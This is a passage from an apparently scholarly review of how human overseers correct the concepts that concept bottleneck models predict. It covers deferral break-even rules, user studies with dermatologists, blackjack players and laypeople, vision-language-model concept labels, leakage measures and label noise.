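The rule p − a > λ predicts where deferral stops. A model that picks the likelier of two values is right at least half the time, so the human's advantage, p − a, can't exceed 0.5 for a perfect human, 0.3 for one who is 80% accurate, and 0.1 for one who is 60% accurate. In the simulations, deferral had almost stopped by the time λ reached those values.

An overseer who is less accurate than the model on average can still improve its concepts if the model defers the right ones. One simulated human got 80% of the concepts right, while a version of the model that never deferred got about 85%, so letting the human overwrite every concept would have lowered accuracy. When deferring carried no penalty, the model handed 58% of the concepts to the human, and together they got 87.9% right, better than either alone.

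However, the answers did not improve. Even perfect concept values raised answer accuracy by only about eight points, so a three-point gain in the concepts might raise it by a point or two. A test set of 200 examples is too small to detect that reliably.

Adding the option to defer can also lower accuracy slightly. With the 60% human and λ at 0.5, the model never deferred and got 81.6% of the concepts right, compared with 85.1% for the version without the option.

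On bird photographs, the simulated human's answers about concepts reflected the original annotators' uncertainty, but it always knew the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and deferring concepts brought no overall advantage, though it helped with individual pictures. For one sharp-tailed sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts, including the colour of underparts half hidden by grass. It identified the species correctly with the human's replies but not with its own values.

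Pugnana and colleagues also tested ordinary pictures with a concept list that couldn't separate deer from cats. With λ at zero, a model that could defer only concepts answered 90.7% correctly. When it could also defer the final answer, accuracy rose to 98.4%, with people naming about 18% of the pictures. Nearly anyone can tell a deer from a cat, so a layperson can make up for this gap in the list. With a list that couldn't separate two species of sparrow, deferring the final answer would help only if the overseer could tell them apart.

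### Random and systematic mistakes

An overseer who is 80% accurate may be equally likely to err on every concept, or may be nearly perfect on most concepts and very poor on one. Most of these simulations cover only random mistakes. Pugnana and colleagues' artificial humans were equally good at every concept, so their model had no individual weak spots to learn. The digit experiment also spread the overseer's uncertainty evenly, and Park and colleagues picked the concepts to corrupt at random.

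Skirzyński and colleagues compared the two patterns using their cartoon robots. They simulated an expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and had a large language model correct concepts from the pictures. Both were right about 80% of the time overall, but the simulated expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved 11%. The language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and left the rest alone, the gains swapped too.

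The same experiment shows that an overseer who makes mistakes can correct too much. When the concept list came from the true rule, accuracy was as follows.

| Corrector | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

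The break-even rule suggests why the expert did best with a single correction. The program first picks a concept that is likely to change the answer, often the knees, which the model gets right only half the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time improves on that. Further corrections probably involve concepts that the model already gets right more than 80% of the time. Two other, more elaborate designs started with higher accuracy, 86.8% and 87.3%, and one correction by the same expert lowered it to 85.4% and 84.4%.

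Real people's mistakes often follow patterns, some of which come from a lack of domain expertise. Participants in CUB-S rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even for birds that were buff. A birdwatcher would know the word, and a beginner with a short glossary might do nearly as well. But as Collins and colleagues point out, even an expert may be unable to help with a feature that isn't visible.

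Recruiting more laypeople works better against random mistakes than against shared ones. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if none of them thinks of "buff", they will outvote the one birdwatcher who does.

### Modelling one overseer's competence

A developer with a record of a person's past answers can look for such patterns. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does this with a confusion matrix for each expert, a table of how often the expert gave each answer for each true label. The model produces a set of plausible labels. If the set contains more than one, the program calculates each expert's past accuracy on those labels alone and asks the most accurate expert.

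Suppose a model has narrowed a photograph down to a Savannah or a Le Conte's sparrow, and two people are available to help. An expert correctly identifies 90% of all birds but only 60% of these two species, while a local birdwatcher correctly identifies 70% of all birds and 95% of these two. The method would refer the photograph to the birdwatcher, whereas a ranking by general expertise would wrongly favor the expert.

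The program also doesn't have to accept the reply unchanged. Deferral methods usually choose between the model's prediction and the expert's answer exactly as given. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats consulting an expert and adopting the answer as separate decisions, and its method learns to correct the answers of particular experts. If a radiologist consistently grades knees half a grade too high, subtracting half a grade fixes the problem. A consistent error like this does a lot of damage while nobody knows about it, but it is easier to correct than a random one. The language model that guessed about knees can't be corrected this way because its guesses contained no information, so the only remedy is to ask someone else about knees.

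Records also go out of date as people learn, tire or forget. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose competence changes over time. The model's accuracy needs checking too, since the break-even rule depends on it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) estimates a language model's accuracy on different inputs while it is in use, from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases.

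These methods mostly decide who should supply a whole answer. Using them to correct concepts would require a lot of testing to measure each overseer's performance on each concept. Fifty test judgements on each of the 28 groups of bird attributes would be 1,400 per person, whereas the participants in CUB-S gave 56 each.

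## Experiments in which doctors and laypeople corrected concepts

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from programs that stand in for people, and the few experiments in which real people change a model's concepts are recent. Five years after Koh and colleagues published their oracle results, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) described their two studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first to examine how people work with a concept bottleneck model on a shared task.

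Some medical papers sound as if clinicians took part when none did. *NeRD* (2026) reports an experiment on "clinician intervention" in which a program replaced wrong concepts in skin diagnoses with the dataset's annotations. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.3 corrections per case. But the program corrected only cases where the model's diagnosis was already known to be wrong, so it could not turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. A clinician, who would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, could. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, calls its corrections an oracle analysis and leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

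### Twelve doctors and a skin model

Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors (consultants and trainees) with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photographs as malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used them to predict whether the growth was malignant. It got 91.2% of the concepts and 88.5% of the diagnoses right on its test images, but only 70% of the diagnoses on the study's ten images.

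The doctors saw the model's answer and a slider for each concept, running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Moving a slider immediately updated the answer. Half of the doctors also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced a prediction.

Seven doctors moved sliders a total of 93 times, and two of them made almost 60 of those changes. The seven correctly diagnosed 55 of their 70 images (78.6%), compared with 39 of 50 (78.0%) for the five doctors who changed nothing (p = 0.46). With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten points in either direction.

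The comparison is also imprecise because it covers all ten images per doctor, although the doctors changed concepts on only 32 of the 120 occasions when they could have. As Bogani and colleagues point out, no group of doctors worked without the model, so nobody knows how much the model contributed to the 78%.

Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the doctor moved the slider once and left it close to 0 or 1. Only 48 of the 93 changes met this definition. The other 45 went to intermediate values or back and forth, which suggests that the doctors were testing what the model responded to. All 11 changes by doctors with saliency maps were exploratory in this way. These doctors had plenty of domain expertise and were using some of the session to acquire model knowledge. They made fewer changes as the session went on, perhaps because they had learned what they wanted to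 know or because the novelty wore off.

The doctors' changes generally made the list of concepts more accurate, or at least no less so, but they did not improve the model's answers. Its accuracy stayed close to its starting level after one to three concepts were changed. The doctors were more likely to intervene when they disagreed with the model. Their own diagnosis matched its first answer on 66% of the images where they changed something, compared with 82% of the others. After the changes, the model's answers still matched the doctors' diagnoses on 66% of the images where they had intervened.

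### Why better concepts did not give better answers

Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the doctors rely on different concepts, so the doctors corrected features that they considered important but that the model gave little weight to. This would be the same problem the birdwatcher had with the white throat.

The dataset may also be why the doctors' corrections did not help. The photographs come from SkinCon, on which Shin and colleagues found that even an oracle's corrections raised the error of models trained in two of the three usual ways. If perfect corrections would not have helped this model either, the doctors' skill does not explain the result. Without an oracle's results for the same model and images, we cannot tell whether this is the case.

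A third possibility is that the doctors corrected too little. If a model misses one sign of melanoma and wrongly detects another, the two mistakes can cancel out, so that the diagnosis is right. A doctor who then removes the false sign without adding the missing one makes the list of concepts more accurate but the diagnosis wrong. Doctors who changed anything changed an average of 2.5 of the 22 concepts per image, so they could have left other mistakes uncorrected.

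Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, offer a way to tell these explanations apart. They simulated corrections to breast ultrasound concepts, taking the true values from two experienced readers and a senior colleague who settled their disagreements. For each correction they measured the change in the model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The harm H is the average size of the increases in loss, and the gain G is the average size of the decreases, both taken over all corrections. Then

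loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

A result near zero can mean that large harms and gains cancel out, or that the model barely responds to anyone's corrections. In the first case, an overseer might do better by correcting more of the listed concepts, whereas in the second, the developers need to change the model.

Lai and colleagues also show that protecting a model from harmful corrections can reduce the benefit of corrections by more than it reduces the harm. They compared training that reduced the average loss over an image's possible partial corrections with training that reduced the loss after the worst of them. When both started from the same predictions, training against the worst case lowered the harm but lowered the gain by more in all 21 comparisons. For Furby and colleagues' skin model, the small number of changed answers suggests that the model barely responds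 to corrections, but their published results give only the net effect.

### Blackjack players with a good model and a worse one

The second study by Furby and colleagues had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who ranged from novices to skilled blackjack players. Each played 15 games, the first without the model. The model took a picture of the cards as input and predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. It then used these concepts to suggest a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

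Furby and colleagues used two versions of the model. The accurate one got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves right. To make the other less accurate, they trained it on a deck whose aces and sevens had an unusual design, and it got 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of moves right. They divided the players into eight groups of 13, four for each version. Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did.

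| What the player had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move and sliders, changed nothing | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move and sliders, changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Move, sliders and saliency maps, changed nothing | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Move, sliders and saliency maps, changed concepts | 83.4% | 86.6% |

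Correcting concepts seems to have helped players with the inaccurate model but not those with the accurate one. The largest gap, between 84.3% and 75.7%, is less than twice its standard error, since each figure comes from only part of a group of 13. Across both models, players who changed concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who could have but didn't (p = 0.195). There is stronger evidence that seeing the concepts helped, since players who saw them but couldn't change them made more correct moves than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042).

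The break-even rule would at least predict this pattern. The accurate model had almost nothing to fix, and 73 of the 84 changes people made to it were exploratory. The inaccurate model made mistakes that any player could see, because people can recognise a seven without knowing blackjack.

An overseer can also make results worse without changing a concept. With the accurate model, players could have made about 99% of their moves correctly by accepting every suggestion, but they departed from the suggestions about a fifth of the time and made between 83% and 91% of their moves correctly.

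When players changed a concept, their choice matched the model's first suggestion 77% of the time and its final suggestion 83% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but warn that some of it was misplaced, because accuracy rose only with the inaccurate model. They suggest that doctors treated the model as a second opinion, while unsure players may have followed it.

### The doctors and the players did different tasks

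These two studies can't show that laypeople's corrections help and experts' don't, or that experts resist a model that laypeople obey, because the tasks and models also differed. The doctors had to judge 22 clinical features from a single photograph without the patient's history, whereas the players had to read playing cards. The models differed in accuracy and in how they were likely to respond to a correction. Recognising the concepts takes training in dermatology but not in blackjack, where the training goes into choosing the move and a novice can correct the concepts as well as a professional.

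Differences among the doctors don't show how much expertise an overseer needs either. Those most confident in their ability to diagnose from photographs rated the model's explanations slightly higher than the rest did (0.71 versus 0.64, on a scale up to 1). But these ratings are opinions of the explanations, and Furby and colleagues do not report accuracy by level of experience.

No published experiment seems to have given experts and laypeople the same model, the same cases and the same concepts to correct. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) used a similar design, comparing junior residents, senior residents and consultants reading with and without AI, but they had no concepts to edit. A concept-correction study would also need a group that sees the concepts but can't change them. Otherwise, a layperson's improvement from reading the concepts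 could be mistaken for improvement from correcting them.

### Laypeople with emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues included that group in two much larger studies, both with only laypeople. They recruited participants online in the United Kingdom and analysed results from 705 of them. In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs as Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows.

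The more familiar of the two tasks had the less clear concepts. Everyone has read emails, but the email concepts were fuzzy, including "operational tone" and "update notification". Few people know the sparrows used in the other task, but anyone can look for a striped chest. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird and checked the concept labels by hand. This avoids labelling a photograph with features that the species has but the photograph doesn't show.

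Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support, except for some late recruits to the sparrow study, whom they used to fill up the smaller groups.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
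| Model's answer and its six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored 80%. People who could correct concepts scored slightly higher than that, and clearly higher than people working alone. Compared with people who could see the concepts but not change them, they scored no higher on the emails and only one point higher on the sparrows, and neither difference was statistically significant.

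Even the benefit of seeing the concepts may not come entirely from the model. The instructions for both groups with concepts defined each one and said which answer it pointed to, for example that a striped chest is typical of a Savannah sparrow. The sparrow instructions also included pictures of the relevant part of the bird. The other two groups got no such list, and their sparrow participants had only three example photographs of each species. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a short lesson in telling sparrows apart, which would have worked without a model. That would be encouraging for training overseers, because the lesson was only one page long.

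Support also did not reliably help people catch the model's mistakes. With sparrows that the model classified correctly, people's accuracy rose from 74% without support to 89% with concepts they could change. With sparrows that it got wrong, none of the supported groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the estimates suggest they may have done worse. Support helped more with emails. On those that the model got wrong, people were right 55% of the time when they saw only its answer and 68% of the time when they also saw the concepts.

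### People who choose to correct

People gave the right answer 88% of the time on sparrow photographs where they changed at least one concept, and 79% of the time where they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The nine-point difference for sparrows is the most favourable result for human correction in either study, but the corrections may not account for all of it.

However, the participants decided for themselves whether to correct anything. The instructions asked them to adjust the concepts if they disagreed with the model's list, but about a third of those who could do so never changed one (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). Those who made changes may have been trying harder, and they might have scored well without the option. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never made a change, accuracy in the sparrow group that could correct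 rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. But this comparison is uneven because it removes the least engaged people from only one group.

The paper argues that self-selection probably can't explain everything, because leaving out the same kind of people from the email study did not produce a comparable improvement, as it should have if motivation alone were responsible. This argument has some force, but the supplementary results weaken it. Leaving out the people who never clicked raised the odds of a right answer, relative to people without support, by about a quarter for the emails and a little over a third for the sparrows. So the people who clicked were somewhat better at emails too. Effort may also help more when the features are visible than when they are a matter of interpretation.

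A second analysis deals with motivation more directly by including only people who made at least one correction. Their odds of a right answer were still 2.9 times as high on sparrow photographs where they made a correction as on those where they didn't. For emails, there was no significant difference. Comparing trials by the same people removes most of the difference between keen and bored participants, but people may have made corrections when they could see a feature clearly and would have identified those birds anyway.

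The randomised groups give a rough check on whether the corrections caused the gain. If each sparrow trial with a correction gained nine points from it, the group that could correct should have finished about four points ahead of the group that could only look. It finished one point ahead. With about 86 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a four-point effect, but it shows no sign of an effect that large.

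Exclusions in the sparrow study complicate comparisons with people working alone. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 participants for failing attention checks. Of these, 130 had no support from the model, perhaps because they weren't used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden in it. The unsupported participants who remained had passed a check that was harder for their group. If they were therefore more attentive than the others, the study understates the benefit of support.

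### How often people changed right and wrong values

The studies by Bogani and colleagues show how often real people change a model's wrong concept values (h) and how often they change its right ones (f), rates that the simulations had to assume. Putting these rates into the break-even formula, h / (h + f), gives the accuracy above which people's changes make the list of concepts worse. The calculation treats each change as final, although people could restore the model's value with a second click, and some will have done so.

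| | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values changed (h) | 33% | 22% |
| Right values changed (f) | 5% | 9% |
| Break-even accuracy | 87% | 71% |
| Model's concept accuracy on its test set | about 62% | about 90% |

The last row is calculated from the precision and recall that Bogani and colleagues report for each model. The sparrow model was far below its break-even point, and the email model was far above its own. At these rates, people's changes would raise the accuracy of the sparrow concepts from 62% to about 71%, but lower the accuracy of the email concepts from 90% to about 84%. This fits the finding that corrections were associated with better answers for sparrows but not for emails.

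The last row is only a guide, because the items that participants saw were not typical of the test sets. The model got at most two of the six concepts wrong in each sparrow photograph it classified correctly, so its concept accuracy on those photographs was at least 67%. That accuracy would have to reach 87% before people's changes did net damage. The email study contained more of the model's mistakes than the test set did, so concept accuracy was probably below 90%, but people's changes would help only if it was below 71%.

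People who never clicked lower both rates in roughly the same proportion, so excluding them barely changes the break-even point. However, excluding them raises the estimate of how often a willing layperson changes a wrong concept. Among people who corrected something, the chance of changing a wrong sparrow concept was about one half.

Familiarity with the subject mattered less here than the clarity of the concepts. People corrected features of an unfamiliar bird more reliably than the tone of an ordinary email. When two of the authors independently labelled the study's items, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. If two researchers who have read the definitions can't agree on whether a message has an operational tone, a stranger's correction is unlikely to be very reliable, even if the stranger is an expert on fraud.

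Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may be errors in the concept labels. The labels in the email dataset came from large language models prompted with expert annotations of a subset of the emails. A participant who changed a value counted as right may therefore have been correcting a wrong label. If so, the 9% is too high, and people corrected concepts better than the table suggests.

The doctors' skin model got 91.2% of its concepts right on its test images. By the same arithmetic, a doctor who checked every value on such images would have to change wrong values at more than ten times the rate of right ones to keep the list as accurate as it was. The ratio was about 6.6 for the sparrow participants and about 2.4 for the email participants. Furby and colleagues do not give the doctors' rates. Since the doctors' changes mostly improved the concepts, either they were more selective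 than the laypeople or the model did worse on the ten study images than on its test set.

Wrong concepts can also do harm when people can't correct them. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues looked only at photographs the model had classified correctly. People who could see the concepts but not change them tended to reject the right answer more often as the number of wrong concepts rose, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the two groups was small but statistically significant (p = 0.042). Being able to fix a wrong concept may let people keep a right answer they would otherwise reject, which is a different benefit from improving the model's answer.

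### How many concepts people will look at

Bogani and colleagues deliberately limited each item to six concepts, whereas the standard bird model has 112. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports, from human studies, that people want to work with at most 32 concepts. Furby and colleagues took this into account by putting their concepts in a scrollable list, so that only some were visible at first.

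People change fewer concepts than they read. The doctors, who had 22 concepts, and the blackjack players both changed about two and a half concepts when they changed anything. Oracle experiments that report the benefit of correcting ten or twenty concepts therefore involve more corrections than people made in these studies, and the relevant results are those for the first two or three corrections.

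The choice of concepts is therefore important, and people are not especially good at it. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) collected people's choices of concepts for 900 bird images. Preferences varied, and people had difficulty picking the concepts most informative about the answer. Barker and colleagues propose models that predict from a subset of the concepts, which the user can adjust. On several datasets, a fraction of the full list was enough for the best accuracy. If a short list were chosen by calculation, the overseer would only have to look at a picture and say what is there, which the sparrow participants did fairly well.

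### Researchers who edited their own interests

In an earlier study, *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023), users had all the domain expertise they could need, because the concepts described their own interests. The study's system recommends research papers. It infers a profile of concepts, short phrases such as "passage retrieval", from 20 to 25 papers related to a user's interests, and uses them to rank other papers. The user can delete or add concepts, or tell the system to focus on some and exclude others.

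Twenty computer science researchers each spent 20 to 25 minutes using a paper recommender that inferred a profile of concepts for each user and let them edit it. They found about 74% of the inferred concepts acceptable, and on average they deleted five and added about one. They then used the remaining concepts to adjust their recommendations, and the ranking scores, which are higher when papers the user wants to read appear near the top, rose by 20–47%.

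These gains are much larger than in any of the bottleneck studies, but the concepts may not have caused them. The same researchers also used a comparison system without concepts, in which they could only exclude papers from the original set. Its scores rose by 18–40%, and the difference in improvement between the two systems was not statistically significant. Excluding an unwanted paper may work about as well as naming the unwanted topic. In both cases, the person who made the adjustments also judged the results, and there was no outside record of the right answer to check those judgments against.

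The researchers much preferred selecting concepts to writing them. While adjusting their recommendations, they focused on or excluded a concept 7.2 times on average and added a new one only 0.7 times. The exact terms they wrote may not have mattered much. In a separate simulation, Mysore and colleagues replaced concepts with close alternatives, such as "document retrieval" for "passage retrieval", and found no significant change in recommendation quality. *CLEAR* (2026) has since added an editable interest profile to a deployed recommendation system, where a user's explicit edits take precedence over what the system infers.

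## Concepts labelled by experts, crowds and other models

An overseer can correct "striped chest" only because someone included it in the model's list of concepts and a person or another model labelled the training photographs that show it. With 112 concepts and roughly 4,800 training photographs, the bird model needs more than half a million such labels. Few organisations can pay specialists to produce that many, so developers increasingly use vision-language models instead.

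The replacement pipeline has three steps. First, a person or a language model writes a short description of each concept, such as "striped breast". A vision-language model then labels every training picture. CLIP, an early and widely used one, turns a picture and a text into lists of numbers and scores how closely they match. Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever the text describes. LLaVa, which answers questions about images, outputs yes or no. Finally, developers train the bottleneck model on these labels as if people had supplied them. Some designs skip part of this training and pass CLIP's scores straight to f, the function that computes the answer.

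### Who labelled the standard datasets

Researchers usually judge machine labels against "expert annotations", but the phrase can be misleading. Debole and colleagues applied it to three datasets in 2025, and *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a fourth.

| Dataset | Concepts | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 features, such as "buff nape" | Crowdworkers, then a majority vote within each species |
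| Celebrity faces | 39 traits, such as "big nose" and "attractive" | Manual labelling of traits that need no training to judge |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 42 colours, shapes and sizes | The settings used to draw each picture |
| Skin growths | 7 diagnoses | Medical experts |

Only the skin labels clearly required an expert. The "concepts" in that dataset are diagnoses, and the model predicts whether the growth is malignant, so whoever labels the concepts has already done the model's task.

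Laypeople labelled the bird dataset using birdwatching terms such as "nape", "crown" and "upperparts", so it shows what a crowd can do with a birdwatcher's vocabulary. When a machine's bird labels are worse than the "expert" ones, they are worse than labels made by laypeople.

Researchers also cut the bird list from 312 attributes to the usual 112 by hand. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic methods picked the same 112, because the attributes that best predicted the species were those whose values varied most. A list of 80 came within 0.6% of the full list's performance. Someone still had to write the original 312 attributes, but shortening a good list seems to require statistics more than knowledge of birds.

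### The same vocabulary with different labellers

In their 2025 experiments, Debole and colleagues kept each dataset's own list of concepts and changed only the labeller. The table gives precision, then recall. Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" labels that match the dataset's, and recall is the share of the dataset's "present" labels that the labeller found.

| Labeller | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
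|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVa | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The labellers did best on birds, where a person would need the most specialised words, and worst on coloured shapes. The models must have encountered colours and shapes before, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn pictures look too unlike the photographs these models trained on. The shape vocabulary may also contribute. Its eight sizes run from "miniscule" through "slightly big" to "enormous", and nobody could apply those words without seeing the other pictures.

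Neither model worked from a written description alone, which complicates the comparison. Debole and colleagues gave LLaVa the right answer for each picture in the prompt before asking about the concepts. This could help a great deal with birds, because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same labels. They also trained a separate classifier for each concept to convert CLIP's scores into yes-or-no labels.

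All three labellers were also small. Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to do better but cost more, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since, so these figures don't show what a current model could do. The variation between datasets is probably the more lasting result, and it means that a developer who has checked a labeller on birds knows little about how it will do on faces.

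A crowd can do some of that checking. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to look at sets of ten images and tick the relevant concepts on a list of ten. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, had found 82.8% of the concepts they ticked. Five concepts on each list were random ones that the model had not found, and workers ticked only 7.4% of these, so the model missed little of what they saw. If the other five were all the model's choices, these figures imply that workers accepted only a little over a third of them, so the model seems to have added many concepts that people didn't see.

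### Right answers from poor concepts

A model trained on bad concept labels often still gives good answers, so a developer may not notice that the labels are bad. One of the shape models learned its concepts from CLIP's scores and had to decide whether a picture contained a red pill. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on the answers, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on the dataset's own labels. But the same design did poorly on the concepts themselves when Debole and colleagues tested it in 2026. It scored 0.72 at telling pictures with a concept from pictures without it, where guessing scores 0.5 and the model trained on the dataset's labels scored 0.99.

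To find out whether such models were relying on leakage, the 2025 paper by Debole and colleagues compares how much the learned concept values and the true ones reveal about the answer. The procedure ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. It then predicts the answer from the first concept alone, from the first two, and so on up to the whole list. Each prediction is made twice, once with the model's values and once with the true values:

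gap = score with the model's values − score with the true values

leakage = average gap, counting negative gaps as zero ÷ (1 − average score with the true values)

Suppose a model has three concepts. The true values give a score of 0.2 with the first concept, 0.4 with the first two and 0.9 with all three, while the model's values give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.23. The true values' scores average 0.5, so the leakage is 0.23/0.5, or about 0.47. The model's values for the first concept carry a lot of information about the answer, though the concept itself should carry almost none.

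The next table gives each model's score on the answers, followed by its leakage.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| LLaVa | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, scores passed straight to f | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| CLIP, scores used for training | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
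| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |

The face models predicted a celebrity's recorded sex from the other traits. All of them did this well, but their leakage ranged from 0.41 to 0.99. The model trained on LLaVa's labels leaked most, perhaps because LLaVa's prompt already contained the answer. The model trained on human labels also leaked, and "big lips" and "bald" were among the concepts that leaked most.

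Low leakage doesn't prove that the concepts are good. Grounding DINO's shape concepts leaked almost nothing because they carried almost no information about the answer. The low leakage figures for birds may also make the models look better than they are. The true labels are identical for every bird of a species, so they already identify the species very well, and the learned values can hardly identify it better.

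*ReCAP* (2026) similarly concludes that a correct diagnosis doesn't imply a reliable explanation in medical models that gather concepts one at a time. It chooses concepts in a way that allows for the concept predictor's errors, which made explanations shorter and more reliable without reducing accuracy.

An overseer may catch this problem with no special training, but only by reading the concepts as well as the answers. Debole and colleagues describe a model that detects a necktie where there is none and uses it to classify a face. Anyone can notice that error, but fixing it is harder, since Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting concepts to their true values could lower the accuracy of models trained on a vision-language model's labels.

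### How wrong labels weaken later corrections

Park and colleagues measured the effect of bad training labels by flipping each concept label at random, with a probability of 10% to 40%. They trained bird models on the resulting labels and then let an oracle correct the concepts.

| Labels flipped | None | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts right | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| Birds right, no corrections | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
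| Birds right, every concept corrected | 99.8% | 95.7% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the concept labels flipped, a perfect overseer who corrected all 112 concepts still left the model less accurate than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels. This was because f had learned the wrong weights for the concepts. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" had lost most of its weight, so correcting it could do little, and irrelevant features had gained some weight. Flipping the species labels instead did much less damage.

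These noise levels are more severe than they sound because only about a fifth of the bird labels are "present". Flipping 20% of all labels turns 4% of the total from present to absent and 16% from absent to present, so half of the resulting "present" labels are wrong. That 50% precision is close to the 53% of CLIP's bird labels, although CLIP's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

Most of the damage was in a few concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts were. With 20% of labels flipped, the model got 66% of the susceptible concepts right and 99% of the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

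An overseer would therefore like to correct those first, but identifying them requires a second model trained on clean labels. Park and colleagues instead correct the least certain concepts first. They also train the model with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where small changes do little harm, rather than those that merely fit the training labels best. This makes the model less likely to fit individual wrong labels.

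With 20% of labels flipped, ten random corrections per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Ten corrections to the least certain concepts raised it to 82.0%, and adding the new training method raised it to 85.1%. Most of the gain came from correcting the least certain concepts first, which requires no more from the overseer. With 40% flipped, accuracy was only 12.4% even after ten well-chosen corrections and the new training.

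Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, tackle the same problem by replacing the usual penalty for concept errors with one that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Both methods try to limit the effect of mistakes already in the data. A birdwatcher who spent a day checking the most influential concepts might help as much, but neither team tested that.

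### Spreading a few human labels

VH-CBM, a hybrid that Debole and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses a vision model to extend a small number of human labels. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vision model such as CLIP computes for pictures. CLIP can give similar birds similar embeddings even when it is wrong about whether a particular bird has a striped breast.

A person labels the concepts in a few pictures. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates the value in every other picture, giving more weight to labelled pictures that lie nearby. The similarity of two pictures at distance d is

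similarity = α² × exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

where training sets α, the scale of the scores, and ρ, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. If both are 1, a picture at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.61 and one at distance 3 has a similarity of 0.01. A picture with no labelled neighbours gets a value near the average and a high uncertainty. The program can then ask the person about the concepts for which its uncertainty is highest. In the last step, f learns to compute the answer from these estimates, using all the training pictures.

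Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled pictures and added 60 pictures' worth of labels in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table shows how accurate the concepts were, where 1 is the maximum.

| | Shapes | Faces | Skin | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training pictures labelled | 0.71% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Standard bottleneck, same share | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
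| Best model with machine labels only | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid, using CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
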